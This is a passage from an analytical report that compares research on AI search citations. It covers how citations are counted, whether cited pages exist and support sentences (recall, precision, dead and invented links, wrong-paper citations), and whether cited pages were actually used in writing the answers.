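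These studies count different things. Jiang and colleagues treat a page as cited if ChatGPT attached it to a reference, even when its link doesn't appear separately on the screen. *What Drives AI Citations* counts only addresses linked in the answer, each counted once per answer, and reports an average of 2.0 for ChatGPT. The studies also used different questions, but some of the disagreement between published counts probably comes from different definitions of a citation.

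### Cited pages from outside the results

Some links lead to pages that don't appear in the search results. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that Google's AI Overviews cited with the pages retrieved for the same query. The queries covered "Your Money or Your Life" topics, Google's name for subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do real harm. The overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written pages at the same rank, mainly because of citations to pages outside the retrieved results. This finding depends on telling AI-written pages from human-written ones, which is hard to do reliably.

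"Outside the retrieved results" also has to mean outside the results that the researchers could see. With query fan-out, Google also searches for related queries, and a page may rank well for one of those without ranking for the user's own query. Search Engine Journal reports this explanation from the search-analytics company Ahrefs, along with a separate estimate from BrightEdge that only about 17% of AI Overview citations were among the top ten results. So Google may well have retrieved these pages, but a reader can't tell because AI Overviews don't list the queries or the other pages.

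The figures for ChatGPT differ widely. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues analysed, about 5% of the cited pages weren't among the search results, while RESONEO reports 85% in the quick mode and 31% in the Thinking mode. RESONEO's figures include links from maps and product cards, which have their own data feeds, and company home pages whose addresses the model seems to have written from memory. The agency says it can't yet separate these two kinds of link.

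Graphite's *Five Percent*, another agency's study, adds that since May 2026 ChatGPT has been able to include links in an answer without any visible sign of a search. Graphite therefore stopped treating citations alone as evidence of a search, and readers probably should too.

### ChatGPT and OpenAI's API cite different pages

Most of the precise definitions above come from API guides, but most users never use an API. Jiang and colleagues tested how closely the sources from OpenAI's API match those ChatGPT cites. They asked both the same 80 questions, 20 times each, with matching model versions. The API's full list of sources contained about 23% of the pages that ChatGPT cited in at least one run, and the API's citations contained only 12% to 13%. Adding five pages of ordinary Google results to the API's full list raised the coverage to between 26% and 28%. Coverage was higher, at about half,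 when they compared whole websites rather than individual pages.

Some of this mismatch comes from ChatGPT's own inconsistency. When the researchers asked ChatGPT the same question twice, only about 30% of the pages from the two runs combined appeared in both. When they asked a question twenty times, more than 40% of the pages it found appeared in only one run. The low overlap with the API therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI runs two very different systems, but it does make a developer's log poor evidence of what a particular ChatGPT user saw.

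*Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, found the same problem on a larger scale. Through the API, OpenAI's smaller model GPT-5.4 mini cited 31 websites in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. GPT-5.4 mini ran searches for only half the questions, which must explain some of the difference. Google's API and its AI Overviews were much closer, with 457 and 468 English-language sites.

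### Who gets the credit

A scholarly citation normally names the author, but the citation formats of OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic have no author field. OpenAI and Microsoft supply the page's title, and Anthropic supplies both the title and the passage. In xAI's format, the "title" of a text citation is only its number in the answer, such as "1" for the first citation.

A model can still name an author in the sentence itself. But if it has only a title and two hundred characters of text, the author's name may be missing, and the credit then goes to a website. That might be good enough for a newspaper, since readers recognize its name, but a historian whose article is on a large publisher's site may get no mention.

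When several pages share a citation marker in ChatGPT, the marker names only the first page's site and shows "+1" or a similar number for the rest, according to RESONEO. About a third of the pages that ChatGPT attached to citations never came first in a marker. Their links work, but readers have to open the marker to see them.

Other pages often come up in searches but are almost never cited. Papers from arXiv, the preprint server, came up more than 2,600 times in RESONEO's data and received ten citations. Reddit threads followed a similar pattern. RESONEO concludes that ChatGPT reads such pages "to form a view" and shows readers ordinary web pages instead. The counts don't establish that, because a search can return a paper that contributes nothing to the answer. If RESONEO is right, those papers and threads are in the same position as Greenberg's six critical papers, which the later literature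 hardly mentioned.

Some AI search products favour sites owned by their parent companies. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) found that 24% of the citations in Baidu's Wenxin went to Baidu-owned sites, nearly 14 times the baseline rate. ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao also favoured their owners' sites, which made up 26% and 14% of their citations. Differences this large are hard to explain by quality alone, though those sites could be unusually useful to Chinese readers.

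Web publishers get very little from a link that nobody follows, partly because advertising pays only when people visit. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cite, but users click a cited source in only about 1% of visits to AI Overviews, according to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). Scholars, by contrast, get what Merton called a "pellet of peer recognition" from a reference whether or not anyone looks it up.

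OpenAI seems to have told its model to give credit. RESONEO published what it presents as ChatGPT's hidden instructions from March 2026, which include the sentence "If you derived any information from a webpage source, you MUST cite it". The stated reason is copyright. If the text is genuine, OpenAI's rule is stricter than many scholars' habits. The 14% to 53% of claims supported only by uncited pages suggest that models don't reliably follow such a rule.

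### A rule on attribution in Britain

At least one regulator has set an attribution rule. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a "publisher conduct requirement" on Google, which it had designated as having strategic market status in general search. Under the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI, and must explain clearly how it uses that content. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, which includes individual bloggers as well as newspapers.

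The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* explains that Google must credit publishers clearly when its AI features show their content, with links users will readily notice, and must give them data on how users engage with the material. According to the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, and three more months to provide a page-by-page control. Publishers who withhold their content from the AI features must not lose their place in the rest of Google Search.

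A visible link would be an improvement in some cases. In February, Khromova (2026) reported in *Gemini 3 and a Google bug* that one in ten AI Overviews showed no sources, partly because of a fault that Google said it was fixing. As the British Copyright Council describes it, the rule protects publishers from going unmentioned but doesn't require the linked page to support the sentence or the link to name an author. It applies to Google but not to ChatGPT or Perplexity.

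Outside Google, attribution rules are mostly contractual. OpenAI requires developers who display web results, or information from them, to show inline citations as "prominent, clickable links". It does not require them to display the longer list of sources.

### Would other labels be better?

The simplest proposal is to call the links "links", as OpenAI did in 2024. Readers expect little more from a "link" than a page that opens. "Citation" suggests that somebody looked at the page and found the point there, but ChatGPT opened about one in eighty of the pages in RESONEO's data. "Source" suggests that the information came from the page, which nobody can guarantee for the thousands of pages under "More". The longer list could be headed "pages consulted".

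Even "pages consulted" slightly overstates what the model did. Someone who had seen only an article's title and two hundred characters of its text wouldn't normally say they had consulted it. Most of the list would be more accurately called "search results", and the few pages the model read could be called "pages opened".

The case for keeping the word "citation" is that it distinguishes the markers after sentences from the other links in AI answers. A marker ties a sentence to a page where the reader can look for support. The other links lead to maps, shops, videos and the company's own pages, and in some of the AI Overviews that lost their sources, internal links and large YouTube panels replaced them. Keeping this distinction clear matters more than avoiding a slightly grand word.

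The word "citation" also gives users grounds for complaint. If a marker leads to a page that doesn't support the claim, such as the one about repainting the bridge, a user can fairly call it a false citation, even though it works as a link because it opens the right address. A company that switched to "links" would be more modest about its product, but it would also be accountable for less. People still call a reference a citation when they know the author copied it without reading the source, which weakens the usual objection that no one has read the page.

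These arguments are mostly about different lists. It is reasonable to call a marker attached to a sentence a citation, at least if a citation means something that supports a claim, but that is no reason to use the word for every page an agent came across. xAI could rename "All Citations" to "pages encountered" without losing anything. OpenAI's "sources" is less misleading, but it still lists pages that supplied nothing alongside a page that supplied the key figure.

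Some proposals would change what the reader sees rather than what it is called. The Australian research centre ADM+S suggests showing how many sources are behind each citation icon and ranking the cited sources by authority. The number would be easy to add. Ranking would require Google to decide who is authoritative on a political question, and many publishers would contest its decision. Strauss and colleagues want every company to publish a standard record of the pages retrieved, each with an identifier and a relevance score, so that outsiders can compare the pages retrieved with the pages cited. This would help auditors and publishers far more than ordinary readers.

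The most useful change for readers is probably to attach the source passage to the citation marker, as Anthropic has already done for developers. Someone who points at the link after the sentence about Oxley Mill and sees a line about paint can judge whether it supports the sentence without knowing what the company means by "citation".

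## Whether the cited page exists and supports the sentence

A citation marker can fail in several ways. The link may not open, or it may lead to a copy of the document on another site or to a different document. The page may be about another topic, or it may be on the right topic but not support the sentence. The page about repainting the bridge at Oxley Mill has only this last problem, since it opens and is about the right bridge but doesn't mention lorries.

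A program can quickly check whether thousands of links work. Checking whether a page supports a sentence requires reading the page, and in most recent studies a language model does this. The figures for dead links are therefore easier to trust than the figures for support, which vary widely. For Google's AI Overviews, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found no support for 11% of claims, while Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found none for about 43% of statements with a citation.

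### What counts as support

A common definition of support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A page P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s". The paper calls such a sentence "attributable to identified sources".

A page can support a sentence without containing it. For example, a Wikipedia paragraph is offered as the source for the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The paragraph doesn't give his age, but it says that he was born in February 1943 and that the album appeared in November 1968, so the reader can work it out.

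A checker has to know exactly what a sentence means before testing whether the cited page supports it. If a chatbot answers a follow-up question with "he was 25 years old", the checker first has to work out from the conversation who "he" is. Even "George Harrison was 25 years old" can't be checked without knowing what date it refers to. Other sentences, such as "Harrison died over 15 years ago", depend on the date of the answer.

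Readers can disagree about how the definition applies, because they differ in what they know and how sure they want to be. Suppose a page gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and an answer says that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that the answer means the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues list this among the hard cases.

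Support is also different from truth, since a page can support a false sentence by containing the same mistake. The definition doesn't cover the quality of the source, which needs separate tests. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, a model graded the accuracy and completeness of AI Overviews on health questions, using checklists written by physicians. Overviews whose statements closely matched their cited pages scored no better than the others.

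### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this definition into two scores for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences needing support that get it from their cited pages:

recall = sentences that their cited pages fully support / sentences that need support

Citation precision is the share of markers whose page helps to support the sentence:

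precision = (F + P) / N

Here N is the number of markers in the answer, and F is the number whose page supports the whole sentence. P is the number whose page supports only part of the sentence, counted only if the sentence's cited pages support all of it together and none does alone. For example, an answer might include the sentence "Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol" and cite one page for each benefit. Both markers count toward P, because both pages are needed to support the sentence. If the second page were about bicycle repairs, neither marker would count toward P, even though the first page still supports half the sentence.

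An answer that cited the entire web after every sentence would have very high recall but very low precision. Liu and colleagues therefore also calculate the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is high only if both are high.

Suppose an AI answer about the Oxley Mill bridge has ten sentences that need support. Eight have citation markers, and the cited pages support six of those eight. Nine of the answer's twelve markers lead to a page that helps support the sentence. Recall is 6/10, or 60%, and precision is 9/12, or 75%. A researcher who scores only the sentences with markers gets 6/8, also 75%, and might reasonably call that the share of supported sentences. Both 6/10 and 6/8 are correct, but 6/10 also counts the two sentences without markers.

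Scoring only the cited sentences can reward a system for removing citations. If the system removed the markers from its two unsupported sentences, its score for cited sentences would rise from 75% to 100%, while recall would stay at 60%. The answer would be no better, and readers would have two more sentences with nothing to check them against.

Researchers also have to decide which sentences need support. Liu and colleagues include every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", and leave out only things like questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself. Scholars don't usually cite sources for facts this well known. The stricter rule makes more sense for a machine that can get obvious things wrong, but it lowers recall for systems that cite the way scholars do.

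Liu and colleagues had 34 people apply these measures to Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in early 2023. On average, recall was 51.5% and precision 74.5%. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that on one group of questions in ALCE, a test set from the same year, even the best models' answers lacked complete support half the time. Those models are now obsolete, but the measures are still used.

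An engine with precise citations may not give helpful answers. In the 2023 results, the engines whose answers people found more helpful had less precise citations, with a correlation of −0.96 (though across only four engines). Liu and colleagues suspect that some engines were copying sentences from the pages they cited. A copied sentence nearly always matches its page, but it may have little to do with the question.

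### Links that don't open

Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 web addresses that ten models had given in response to 100 research questions. A link can be dead because the page has disappeared or because the model made the address up, so they looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They treated the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and the address as invented if it didn't.

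Across ten models, all now old, between 5% and 18% of each model's links were dead, and between 3% and 13% were apparently invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of apparently invented links, about 3%. Google's Deep Research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest, 13.3%.

Rao and colleagues conclude that Deep Research agents invent web addresses more often than AI search does (10.7% of links, against 4.8%). But they tested only two agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5% of its links, a lower rate than six of the eight search models. The agents' higher overall rate therefore seems to reflect Google's product, and it doesn't show that long research makes models invent links.

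The archive method has a weakness too, because the Wayback Machine hasn't saved every page. A real page that it missed and that later disappeared counts as invented. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but they acknowledge in a footnote that missing copies raise the rate. This problem doesn't affect the total share of dead links.

Some websites, often those of scientific journal publishers, refuse requests from programs while letting people in. Rao and colleagues didn't count such refusals as dead links. This seems right, because when they opened a sample of the refused pages in a real browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, though often behind a paywall or a robot check. Reddit also limits automated checks. In a second, larger test, counting every Reddit link as dead would have raised GPT-5.1's dead-link rate from 8.5% to 26.7%.

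That second test covered 168,021 addresses from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions by experts in 32 fields. About 8% were dead, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. But these addresses came from data that the search tools returned, which for OpenAI was the "sources" list of everything the model consulted. The 8% therefore includes pages that readers would not have seen cited.

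Dead links are probably the easiest citation problem to fix. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a small program that checks whether an address works, and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including GPT-5.1, which had started at 16%. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same program but kept proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were dead.

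Many newer models rarely give links that don't open. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models and found that more than 94% of links opened for 12 of them. The exceptions were two open models, Llama 4 Maverick (81%) and OSS-120B (84%).

### Real documents, but the wrong ones

A link that opens can still lead to a document that has nothing to do with the sentence. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, gives an example from a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model wrote that a vaccine remained about 91% effective against symptomatic COVID-19, which is roughly correct, and even named the right trial. But the PubMed number it gave belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. (PubMed is the main index of medical papers, and every paper in it has a number.)

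Jeong asked three open models (GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4) to research unsettled biomedical questions using ten databases. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, pointed to a record that didn't exist. A first count was more than ten times higher because it included records as missing when the databases had only temporarily refused requests.

A language model then checked whether the title and abstract of each real paper supported the claim. It found no support in 15.9% of the citations. The figure was 10.6% with a second model from a different company, Claude Opus 4.7. Jeong calls these "wrong-paper" citations, though they must also include papers on the right subject that don't support the claim.

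The contrast between 0.7% and 15.9% is a little misleading, because some of the wrong papers in Jeong's results may come from invented PubMed numbers that happened to match a real record. PubMed numbers run in sequence, and most numbers in the range belong to some paper, so an invented one will often lead to a real article about something else, whereas an invented web address usually leads to an error page. Rao and colleagues describe an early case in which ChatGPT made up five references on a medical topic, and the PubMed numbers belonged to unrelated papers.

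The judges disagree about more than the headline result. Jeong's first judge, GLM-5.1, was also one of the three models being tested, though it found no support for 57% of its own 97 citations. A preliminary check by people who weren't medical experts found fewer wrong papers than the models did. The paper gives the share of citations that support only part of a claim as 28% in one place and 47% in another. If 47% is right, only 37% of the citations fully support their claims.

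In medical journals, about 8% of quotations have a major error, so Jeong's models did worse than human authors, but not by a huge margin. The comparison is loose because Jeong's judges mostly saw abstracts, and a paper can support a claim that its abstract doesn't mention. But when a judge read the full text of 149 papers, the share without support was almost the same, at 16.1%.

Jeong also had a language model write a reference answer for each question, as background for the grading. Nearly all the PubMed numbers in these answers were real, but about 74% of the roughly 360 citations checked didn't support the claim. If Jeong had used these answers as an answer key, models would have earned points for repeating bad citations.

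### Copies of the right article

A link can also lead to the right text on the wrong site. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reported a test of this in March 2025. Researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, so the task wasn't especially hard.

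The tools invented links and cited syndicated or unauthorized copies of articles. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee accurate citations. The tools were also bad at reporting that they couldn't find an article. The paid tools gave more confident wrong answers than the free ones.

These tools have changed a lot since then, and few people ask a search engine to identify an excerpt. But most studies of whether cited pages support the answers can't detect when a page is a copy. A word-for-word copy supports a sentence as well as the original does, so it would pass all three of Onweller and colleagues' checks, which are whether the link opens, whether the page is on topic, and whether it supports the claim.

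Whether a copy is a bad citation depends on what the reader wants from it. Someone who only wants to verify the sentence can use either version, unless the original has since been corrected. The writer and publisher of the original lose any visits the link brings, and the copy may name neither of them. A newspaper that lawfully reprints a news agency's story under the agency's name seems like a good source to cite, but a site that scraped the story and removed the name doesn't.

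### Pages on the right topic that don't support the sentence

In a test by Onweller and colleagues, citations failed most often because the cited page didn't support the facts in the sentence. They gave 130 research questions to agents running on 14 models and extracted each sentence with the page cited for it. A program tested whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it.

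For the 11 leading commercial models, 81% to 96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% supported the sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score and GPT-5 Mini the lowest. Almost all of GPT-5.4's links opened and 94% led to a relevant page, but only 48% supported the facts. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages will therefore overestimate how often the links support the answer.

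Part of the method makes these scores lower than a human reader's would be. If several sentences have no marker and the next one does, the software assigns that marker to all of them. Writers sometimes use one reference for a whole passage, but the marker may apply only to the last sentence, and then the page fails several times for claims it wasn't cited for. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, count only the markers inside each sentence.

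The software also judges each page on its own. In the cycling example, each page supports only half of the sentence, so both could fail, while Liu and colleagues would accept both. A page gets zero if it contradicts the sentence, if the fact is missing, or if the judge is unsure. Researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions to make it better match human judgment, but that wouldn't change these rules.

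Onweller and colleagues then limited how many times an agent could use its tools, mostly to search and read, and raised the limit in steps from 2 to 150. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the sentence.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
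| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points. GPT-5.4 loses more than half of its total between 2 and 10 calls and a good deal more between 100 and 150, while Claude Opus 4.6 declines slowly and levels off. At every setting, more than 92% of the links opened and more than 92% of the pages were on topic.

The results don't include the number of citations at each setting. The starting scores may be based on very few, since 11 out of 14 would give 78.6%, and the sudden drop at 150 calls could be partly chance. The overall direction is more convincing because both models' scores move the same way.

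Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages more easily mixes up which fact came from which page. Alternatively, a model with more material may write more sentences that combine several pages. No single page can fully support such a sentence, so the scoring would mark all its citations as failures even if the sentence is right. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Either way, the fall is directly relevant to Deep Research agents, because Google estimates that a typical task for its agent takes about 80 searches.

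### Google's AI Overviews: 11% or 43%?

The two studies of AI Overviews offer the best chance to see how much a study's method affects its results, because they examined the same product within six months of each other.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into 98,020 claims and looked for each in the text of the cited pages.

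| Result | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler's first Oscar, confirmed by a cited page |
| Vague support | 4.4% | The end time of the 2026 Oscars, inferred from the 2025 ceremony |
| Pages conflict | 1.4% | A film's release year, 2023 on one page and 2024 on another |
| Page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission "orbits" the Moon, but the pages describe a flyby |
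| No page mentions it | 7.0% | A ticket seller for the Coachella festival |

The last three rows add up to the 11%. Most of these are claims that no cited page mentions, rather than claims that misstate what a page says. Every claim had support in about 42% of the overviews, while fewer than half the claims had any support in 3% of them.

Some of the 11% comes from pages the researchers couldn't use. They didn't read social media or YouTube, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Forecasts on weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers fetched them, and more than half of the claims in the climate category failed, though Google may have reported the forecasts correctly.

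In other ways the study's test is lenient. It counts the inference about the Oscars as supported, which many people would not. More importantly, it compares each claim with all the pages the overview cites, not just those linked from its sentence. A sentence about lorries that links to the repainting page would pass if the overview cited the council's notice anywhere else. So the 89% of claims that pass have support somewhere among the cited pages, but not necessarily on the page linked beside the claim.

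Agnoli and colleagues collected overviews in September 2026 for 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models handle health conversations. They scored only the 12,175 statements that had a citation and whose cited pages they could judge. HallOumi, a model built to check whether a text supports a claim, rated 47.1% of those statements as supported. In one failure, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

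HallOumi was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, it marked 54 as supported, while people found support for 67. Agnoli and colleagues used such disagreements to correct the total to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%. They note that Oumi, the organization behind HallOumi, had earlier found support for 67% of statements in AI Overviews.

Agnoli and colleagues think the 11% study got a better result partly because its questions were simpler, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the 11% study, health did better than any other topic, with 94.8% of claims supported, though only 74 of the overviews were about health. In Agnoli and colleagues' own data, the support rate before the correction was 52% for the simplest questions and 46% for the most complex. Limiting the analysis to short questions didn't change their main conclusions either. Trending searches, most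 of which are only two or three words long, might differ from HealthBench questions in some other way, but the choice of judge and of which pages to compare with which sentence probably matters more. Scoring the same overviews by both methods would show whether it does.

Agnoli and colleagues did not score the 4,996 factual statements in the overviews that had no citation. Counting these as unsupported, as Liu and colleagues' definition of recall would, lowers the share of supported statements from 57% to about 40%. Nine percent of the overviews had no citations, and the figure was almost 18% for the riskiest questions, such as those about emergencies.

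### Comparing the support figures

| Study | Systems | What was compared | Judge | Without support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Every claim with all the pages in the overview | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, September 2026 | Statements that had a citation | HallOumi, corrected | 43% |
| Jeong | GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4 | Each citation with the paper's title and abstract | GLM-5.1; Claude Opus 4.7 | 16%; 11% |
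| Onweller and colleagues | 11 leading commercial models | Each sentence with each cited page on its own | A language model | 23% to 61% |

This table is not a sound basis for ranking the products. Jeong's models may look better than GPT-5.4 only because Jeong counts partial support as a pass, while Onweller and colleagues give zero for a missing fact. Rao and colleagues report a similar gap for DeepResearch Bench, a set of research questions that Onweller and colleagues also used. The benchmark's own evaluation put citation accuracy between 78% and 94%, but it tested older models and assumed that the cited pages could be retrieved.

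Even when a citation fails the check, the system may have had evidence for the claim. Amani and colleagues found that many claims by ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were supported only by pages that the search had returned but the answer hadn't cited. Linking to those pages would fix the citations without changing the answer's text.

Comparisons within one study are safer because every system faces the same rules. In Onweller and colleagues' test, newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.4 scored 48%, below GPT-5.2's 59%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54%, below Claude Opus 4.5's 77%. Companies may have been improving other things, or the newer models may write more detailed sentences that are harder to support.

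OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a comparison of 360 reports from nine Deep Research systems. The paper's "evidence" score combines the quality of the sources with how well they support the claims, and the judge looks up cited pages only for selected claims that could change the verdict. A high score would therefore be a good sign for a report, but it doesn't show how often GPT-6's links support the sentences they follow.

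## Whether the cited page was used to write the sentence

Most language models can name the capital of Germany without looking it up. If an AI search product answers "Berlin" and links to a page that gives Berlin as the capital, the page supports the answer. But the model may have written "Berlin" from its training and attached the page because it matched. A reader who checks the link can't tell whether the model used the page to write the answer.

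### Agreeing with a claim and producing it

Researchers use "attribution" for two different relations between a source and a text. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, where the source agrees with what the model wrote, from contributive attribution, where the source helped to produce it. If two models write the same sentence, the same pages corroborate both copies, but different pages may have contributed to each.

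Worledge and colleagues say a source contributed to an answer if the answer's content would change without it. Suppose a model says that the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres. Someone removes one document from the training data, trains the model again and repeats the question. The document contributed if the new answer is "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it is "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance. Retraining a large model for every document would be far too expensive, so researchers have to estimate contribution.

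This definition covers only documents from a model's training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) apply the two terms to retrieved pages. The test is much easier to run on these because an experimenter can change a page in the model's input and ask the question again without retraining anything.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited page, the page supports the statement, and the page influenced the writing of the statement. In the paper's example, a model has two passages about Berlin, one that gives it as the capital of Germany and one that praises its nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first passage and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already had the answer and cites the first passage because the passage agrees with it,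 the citation is correct but unfaithful, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. If the model cites the nightlife passage just because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is both wrong and unfaithful.

For a fact this well known, there may be no clear answer to whether passage 1 influenced the model. If the model's training and the passage would each have been enough to produce "Berlin", removing the passage changes nothing, even though the model may have used it. Experimenters therefore set up cases where the passages and the model's habits would lead to different results, and see what the model cites or writes.

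### When the marker goes in

A system can write a sentence from training alone and then search for a page that agrees with it. The citation can't be faithful, because the system found the page after writing the sentence. Other systems retrieve pages, write the answer with those pages in the input, and then run a separate search to attach links. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design too. That seems slightly too strong, since the second search might return the page the model used, although nothing in the procedure ensures this.

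Markers that the model writes along with the text are more likely to show which pages it used, but this is not guaranteed. Cohere's Command R+, which was trained to answer from documents, works in several steps. It first predicts which passages are relevant and which to cite, then writes an answer without markers, and then writes one with them.

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) describes another order, in which the model selects its evidence before writing. This ties each statement more strictly to a passage but costs more because it takes several runs of the model. Companies rarely explain which order their products use. According to The Decoder, a separate sub-agent handles the citations in Anthropic's research system, so many of the markers are probably added after the text is written.

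*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared writing citations with the text and adding them to a finished draft. It tested four methods of each kind on four datasets, all but one with the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. On ALCE, a set of open questions, the most elaborate method for adding citations afterwards covered 75% of the reference citations, while its counterpart that wrote citations with the text covered 37%. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, citations written with the text scored 94% for correctness and 27% for coverage, while those added afterwards scored 75% and 74%.

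The FEVER scores are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a score of 94% would need recall of at least 89%. Coverage is defined almost the same way as recall, so the reported coverage of 27% must measure something else. The human ratings are easier to follow. Two annotators from a university library found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with added citations and in 69% of the others.

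The methods also differed in more than timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order. None of the scores measures faithfulness. If the result holds up, it is slightly awkward for people who care about faithfulness, because the order less likely to produce faithful citations produced better-supported answers.

### Planting words in other passages

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+ cites passages for their content or for matching words. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and collected its answers. They then took a short phrase that the model had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. A bare phrase like this isn't evidence for anything. They ran the question again with the altered passage and checked whether the model now cited that passage for the phrase.

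The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it came from a random document, 57% when the model had rated it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, about two thirds of the total.

In the abstract, "up to 57% of the citations" refers to the share of planted passages that the model cited in the most successful of the three conditions. It doesn't mean that 57% of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

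In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a control that the original lacked. They used the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its input.

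To find out how much of this the planted words cause, one has to know how often the model would have cited the altered passage anyway. The control is to run the same input without the planted words and subtract:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

For a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited, the second share is zero, because removing the words restores the original input and the model, which always picks its most probable next word, gives its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure that share, and found 17 citations in 7,625 runs.

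The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. After the planting, between 79% and 90% of these passages still have a citation somewhere in the answer. Without the planted words the figure is 100%, because the researchers chose passages that the model had cited, so this count doesn't measure the effect of the planted words. Counting only citations for the planted claim, the effect is between 11% and 20%. Wallat and colleagues also looked at the particular phrase, so their 55% doesn't seem to have this problem.

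The table gives the effect for relevant passages that the model didn't cite. The last three columns show models that other groups trained from the same Qwen model, using rewards for correct answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
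| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results for Qwen2.5-7B as roughly one citation in seven. That fits two of the three datasets, but all three together come to 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. Unfortunately, they can't explain why the rate is so much lower for web text, which is mostly what AI search deals with.
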